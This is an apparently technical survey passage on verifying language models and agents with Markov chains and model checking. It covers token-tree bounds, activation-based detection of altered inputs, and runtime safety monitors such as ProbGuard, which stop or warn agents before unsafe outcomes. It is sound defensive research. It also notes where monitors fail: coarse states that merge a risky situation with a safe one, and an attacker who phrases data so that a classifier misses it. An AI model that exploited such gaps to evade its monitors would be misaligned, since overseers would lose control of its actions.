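Only the variational and Wasserstein abstractions learn a model of the environment from samples. The other methods start from a hand-written description, and any error in it carries over into the verdict. If the real grid tips the robot from B into the hole with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.7, the robot that always moves right fails 22 per cent of the time. An exact check of the hand-written MDP would still give 11 per cent. Repeating the check with different slip probabilities, as in the racetrack stress test, at least shows how much the verdict depends on them.

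## Does the approach extend to language models and agents?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A decoding program then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random. If each state is a prefix, meaning the whole text so far, this process is exactly a Markov chain, because the state contains the entire history.

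However, the full chain is too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 50,000 states after one step and 2.5 billion after two. Spieker and colleagues therefore build only the likely part of the tree and record the total probability of the rest. Because they read the probabilities from the network instead of estimating them by sampling, the only error comes from leaving out the unlikely branches.

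### Cutting the tree

The method builds and checks one chain for each prompt:

1. It runs the network on the current prefix. Every next token with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent gets its own state.
2. The probability of all the other tokens goes, without rescaling, to a terminal state called "low probability". A path also ends there once its total probability falls below one in 10,000.
3. A prefix that breaks the grammar of the output goes to "invalid", and a text still unfinished after 20 tokens goes to "truncated". A finished text counts as a "success".
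4. A separate program labels each finished text according to the requirement. PRISM then answers PCTL queries such as P=? [F ordered]. Because the chain has no loops, a single backward pass gives the exact answer.

Suppose a network writes manufacturing plans with three tokens, "cut", "polish" and "end". A plan must cut the part before polishing it. To keep the tree small, let the threshold be 0.1 and the length limit three tokens. The network gives these probabilities:

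| Prefix | cut | polish | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| cut | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| cut, polish | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| polish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tree contains two correct plans. "Cut, end" has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and "cut, polish, end" has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.12. The plan "polish, end" breaks the rule and has probability 0.15. The two discarded tokens add 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 to "low probability", and the unfinished plan "cut, polish, polish" adds 0.04 to "truncated". The true probability of a correct plan must therefore lie between 0.72 and 0.72 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.85.

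The lower limit holds because the network can write every plan in the tree with the probability shown. All other texts lie in branches that the method cut. The upper limit covers the case where all of these texts are correct. It excludes the probability in "invalid", because no continuation can repair a prefix that the grammar has rejected.

A refinement step narrows the interval by reopening the most probable cut branches. In the example, the most probable is the empty plan, at 0.05. If the grammar forbids empty plans, its probability moves to "invalid" and the upper limit falls to 0.80.

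If the tree contains any violations, a shortest-path algorithm finds the most likely one. Each step with probability p has length −ln p, so adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities. In this example, the algorithm returns "polish, end".

### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues first checked a small network that plans how a factory should make a part. Its input describes the part by six features, which allow 7,840 different parts, and its vocabulary has 53 tokens. The network's developers had released eight versions, each trained on a different share of the parts. Each plan had to start with one shaping operation, followed by any secondary operations and then any finishing operations.

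| Share of parts used in training | Test accuracy | Mean probability of retained completions | Test parts with a certified probability of correct order of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The version trained on 15 per cent of the parts made no mistakes on the test set, but it assigned about 9 per cent of its probability to texts outside the retained completions. Random sampling would sometimes select those texts, although greedy decoding never would.

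From 10 per cent training onwards, no retained completion broke the order, so the certified probability of a correct order equals the retained probability. The last column therefore does not show that the plans become better ordered with more training. A part whose certified probability is below 0.9 may still always get a correctly ordered plan.

For the same reason, a computed violation probability of zero does not prove that violations are absent. The computed probability of a misordered plan is only a lower limit. At 15 per cent training it is zero, but the upper limit averages 0.093. If the true probability were 0.05, a factory that sampled 1,000 plans would get about 50 in the wrong order.

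Expanding the tree further helps only a little. For the version with the most training data, a threshold 50 times lower reduced the discarded probability from 0.025 to 0.019. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remainder to valid alternative plans, each with a tiny probability, but the method does not examine the discarded texts. Five rounds of refinement reduced the median discarded probability from 0.048 to 0.035 at 30 per cent training, and from 0.929 to 0.919 at 1 per cent.

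The most likely violation in the 1 per cent version was a plan that began with grinding, a finishing operation. It had a probability of 0.0035.

The chain also predicts how often a factory would get a correctly ordered plan by sampling several and keeping one that passes the ordering check. If a single plan passes with probability p, at least one of ten passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With the 1 per cent version and a setting that favours likely tokens, ten samples contained a correctly ordered plan for almost every part. But they contained the reference plan for only 56 per cent of parts, compared with 47 per cent for greedy decoding, so a plan can pass the ordering check and still be wrong.

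### Molecules that cannot exist

The second network writes molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. It has 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short prompts, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each finished text described a possible molecule.

For 110 prompts, the explored tree contained no chemically valid molecule. In 94 of these cases every finished molecule was invalid, and in the other 16 there were no finished molecules. For the remaining 90 prompts, finished molecules had an average total probability of 0.248 and valid ones 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of finished molecules belonged to invalid ones.

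These figures describe a small part of the network's output. Even for the 90 better prompts, the finished texts held only about a quarter of the probability, so the average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 0.084 to about 0.84. Sampling would give a much narrower range. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 random texts per prompt would estimate the probability of producing a valid molecule within 20 tokens, with a margin of error of 0.043 at 95 per cent confidence. This takes at most 20,000 runs of the network per prompt, about as much work as building the average tree of 13,150 states. However, the tree gives limits that are certain, and it lists the likely invalid molecules with their exact probabilities.

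### Larger language models

Both networks are tiny by current standards. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 80 times larger than the molecule generator, and the leading models are much larger than that. More parameters mainly make each run of the network slower, but longer texts widen the certified interval. If the tree retains 99 per cent of the probability at every step, it covers 82 per cent after 20 tokens but less than 1 per cent after 500, so the interval then runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

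*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* applies a similar method to language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, looking 2 to 10 tokens ahead. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, up to a maximum of k tokens. Like the later method, it reads the probabilities from the network. Storm then computes, for example, the probability that a text about why "the player" won uses male terms.

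For Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five tokens, the chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability was 0.0365 for male terms and 0.0030 for female terms. In another test, the probability that a continuation closely matched the opening of the novel *Lolita* was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

These are also lower limits, and the paper reports no upper limits. The *Lolita* test used α = 0.9. If each of the five steps kept exactly 90 per cent of the probability, 41 per cent would be left unclassified. The smaller model's true figure could then be as high as 0.47, so the test does not show which model is more likely to reproduce the novel.

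*Beaver* also computes guaranteed upper and lower limits, and updates them as it explores the tree. It handles prefix-closed requirements, meaning that once a text breaks one, no continuation can satisfy it. A verifier can therefore count the whole branch as a violation without exploring it.

### Chains learned from hidden activations

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) estimates a Markov chain from samples. For each token, Llama-7b produces 131,072 hidden values. LUNA compresses these to a shorter list, divides the possible lists into states with a grid or a clustering algorithm, and counts the transitions between states. The finest grid has 15¹⁰ cells, or about 577 billion, so nearly all stay empty.

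Song and colleagues tested whether the transition probabilities differed between normal texts and abnormal ones, such as false answers or inputs that an attacker had altered. They tried 180 settings on language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The difference was statistically significant in only 20 to 64 per cent of settings, depending on the task.

LUNA uses the chain to detect abnormal texts, not to check temporal formulas. In one example, a language model wrote that water vapour is denser than air, and the chain entered a state associated with false answers at the word "denser". The best reported result was an AUC of 83 per cent for detecting attacks, meaning that a random altered input received a more suspicious score than a random normal one 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With so many settings, a user would need labelled examples to choose one and fresh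 examples to measure its accuracy.

### Predicting when an agent will fail

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calls to software tools, and receives their results. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and uses it to warn of unsafe outcomes before they happen. *Pro2Guard* (2025) describes an earlier version of the tool under its original name.

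In ProbGuard, the user defines each state by a few yes-or-no facts. In the main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts transitions between these states and applies Laplace smoothing to the transitions the user considers possible. PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, starting from each state. When this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

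#### Results for a household agent

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. Without the monitor, 40.63 per cent of runs became unsafe and 59.38 per cent completed the task. The two figures add up to 100 per cent, so the results also show roughly how many good runs the monitor spoiled.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed runs |
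|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same proportion. ProbGuard does better, but its strictest setting prevents 82 per cent of completed runs along with 94 per cent of unsafe ones.

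Warnings give a much better trade-off. Some of their benefit may come from simply reminding the agent about safety rather than from the prediction. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not compare ProbGuard with a fixed reminder at every step.

#### Results for a driving system

The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, with less than a second's notice in three scenarios.

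Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds ahead at θ = 0.7. But the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 100 per cent at θ = 0.7, where the monitor did no better than one that always sounds the alarm.

#### Sample size and delay

Thirty runs are too few for the guarantee that ProbGuard's theory describes. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating one safety probability to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 185 to 1,016 runs. A guarantee for all CTL properties takes 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household agent. For the driving system it takes an impractical number, because the system stays in the same state for very long periods. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs estimate the overall probability of an unsafe outcome only to within about 0.25, more than the distance between neighbouring thresholds.

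With so little data, smoothing can itself cause an alarm. If the household agent has visited a state three times without an accident, and one of the state's four possible successors is unsafe, smoothing gives that successor a probability of 1/7. The probability of staying safe is then at most 0.86, below the strictest threshold.

Speed is less of a problem. Each check took about 0.1 seconds in the driving system. For the household agent, a fresh calculation took 0.43 seconds, but looking up stored results took less than 0.05 seconds for chains of up to 32 states.

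### Learning the model while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates a learned MDP after each of an agent's actions and checks it with Storm. The demonstration uses RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The developer defines states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the tools are the MDP's actions. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper gives no figures for accuracy, false alarms or delay.

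AgentGuard reports the highest probability of success over all possible choices of tools, which can greatly overstate the agent's actual probability of success. Suppose the agent searches the code 75 per cent of the time and then succeeds with probability 0.2. Otherwise it looks for similar function calls and succeeds with probability 0.6. Its actual probability of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30, but the highest probability in the MDP is 0.6. A Markov chain that included how often the agent makes each choice would give 0.30.

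Hand-made states also need revision whenever the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns the states with a decision tree, which divides recorded situations using the yes-or-no questions that best predict the agent's next tool. For example, if an agent commits its code whenever the tests have passed and otherwise reruns them, "have the tests passed?" predicts the next tool perfectly, so the tree uses it to divide the situations.

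This criterion can merge situations that carry different risks. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file and one that has not may both send an email next. The criterion does not require the tree to separate them, although only the first agent can leak the file.

TriCEGAR also flags runs that are unlikely under the learned model. Koohestani and colleagues tested this on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal sequences of file operations, all randomly generated. The tool detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reading to writing, but it raised many false alarms about the ratio. The researchers attribute these false alarms to states that are too general. They plan to use counterexamples to split such states, but the program does not do this yet.

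### Bounding violations without assuming independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. Here the uncertainty comes from a different source, the unreliable classifiers that supply some of the facts the monitor needs.

In the paper's example, an agent must not send an outside service any message that mentions a certain company. A classifier gives two earlier messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of mentioning it. A monitor that turns each probability into a yes or no at 0.5 would allow the call to the service, because both are below the threshold. If the two messages were independent, the probability that at least one mentions the company would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59, but messages from the same conversation rarely are.

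The method therefore calculates the highest risk consistent with the classifier's two figures. It treats the probabilities of the four possible combinations of the two yes-or-no facts as unknowns, which must add up to 1 and match those figures. The risk is highest when the messages never both mention the company, which gives 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the monitor blocks the call.

With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 facts, so an exact calculation is too slow. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. The answer is never lower than the true worst-case risk, but it may be higher, so the monitor may block some safe actions.

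The guarantee depends on the error rates entered for each tool. An engineer can estimate upper limits for these from test results, using the Clopper-Pearson formula. If a tool that removes personal data fails three times in 1,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The method assumes that attackers cannot affect this rate. An attacker who learned to phrase personal data so that the tool missed it would invalidate the limit.

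On benchmarks for agents that use a computer terminal, the method gave a better trade-off between security and useful work than earlier methods. It needs no recorded runs of the agent and makes no Markov assumption. However, it assesses only the agent's next action, whereas ProbGuard tries to predict danger several steps ahead.

### What an agent's state has to contain

A language model chooses its next action from everything in its context, including the user's instructions, earlier tool results and its own notes. ProbGuard's states record only a few facts. Suppose the household agent is outside the kitchen with the stove on, and it breaks the safety rule in 10 per cent of runs when it is fetching a package and in 70 per cent when it has started a long cleaning job. If the two cases are equally common, the chain gives both a risk of 40 per cent, so no threshold can stop the cleaning runs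 without also stopping the package runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors of this kind.

The warnings cause another mismatch. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without a monitor and does not update it during use. The first warning changes the agent's prompt, so the recorded runs may no longer predict what the agent will do.

An auditor could also predict danger without a chain by taking the recorded runs that passed through the current state and counting how many later became unsafe. This would give the average risk in that state even if the states do not form a Markov chain. The chain combines parts of different runs, which could make its estimates more stable when data are scarce. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether the chain improves the predictions.

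*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies which kinds of automata can represent standard agent designs with limited memory. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) covers language models that choose actions without memory of earlier steps. Its tool describes the current state of a known MDP to the language model in words and reads an action from the reply. It then builds and checks the resulting Markov chain, as it would for any other trained policy. Because the language model is not given the earlier steps, the MDP's states contain everything that can affect its choice. If an agent needed to remember an instruction or an earlier tool result, the state would have to include that information.
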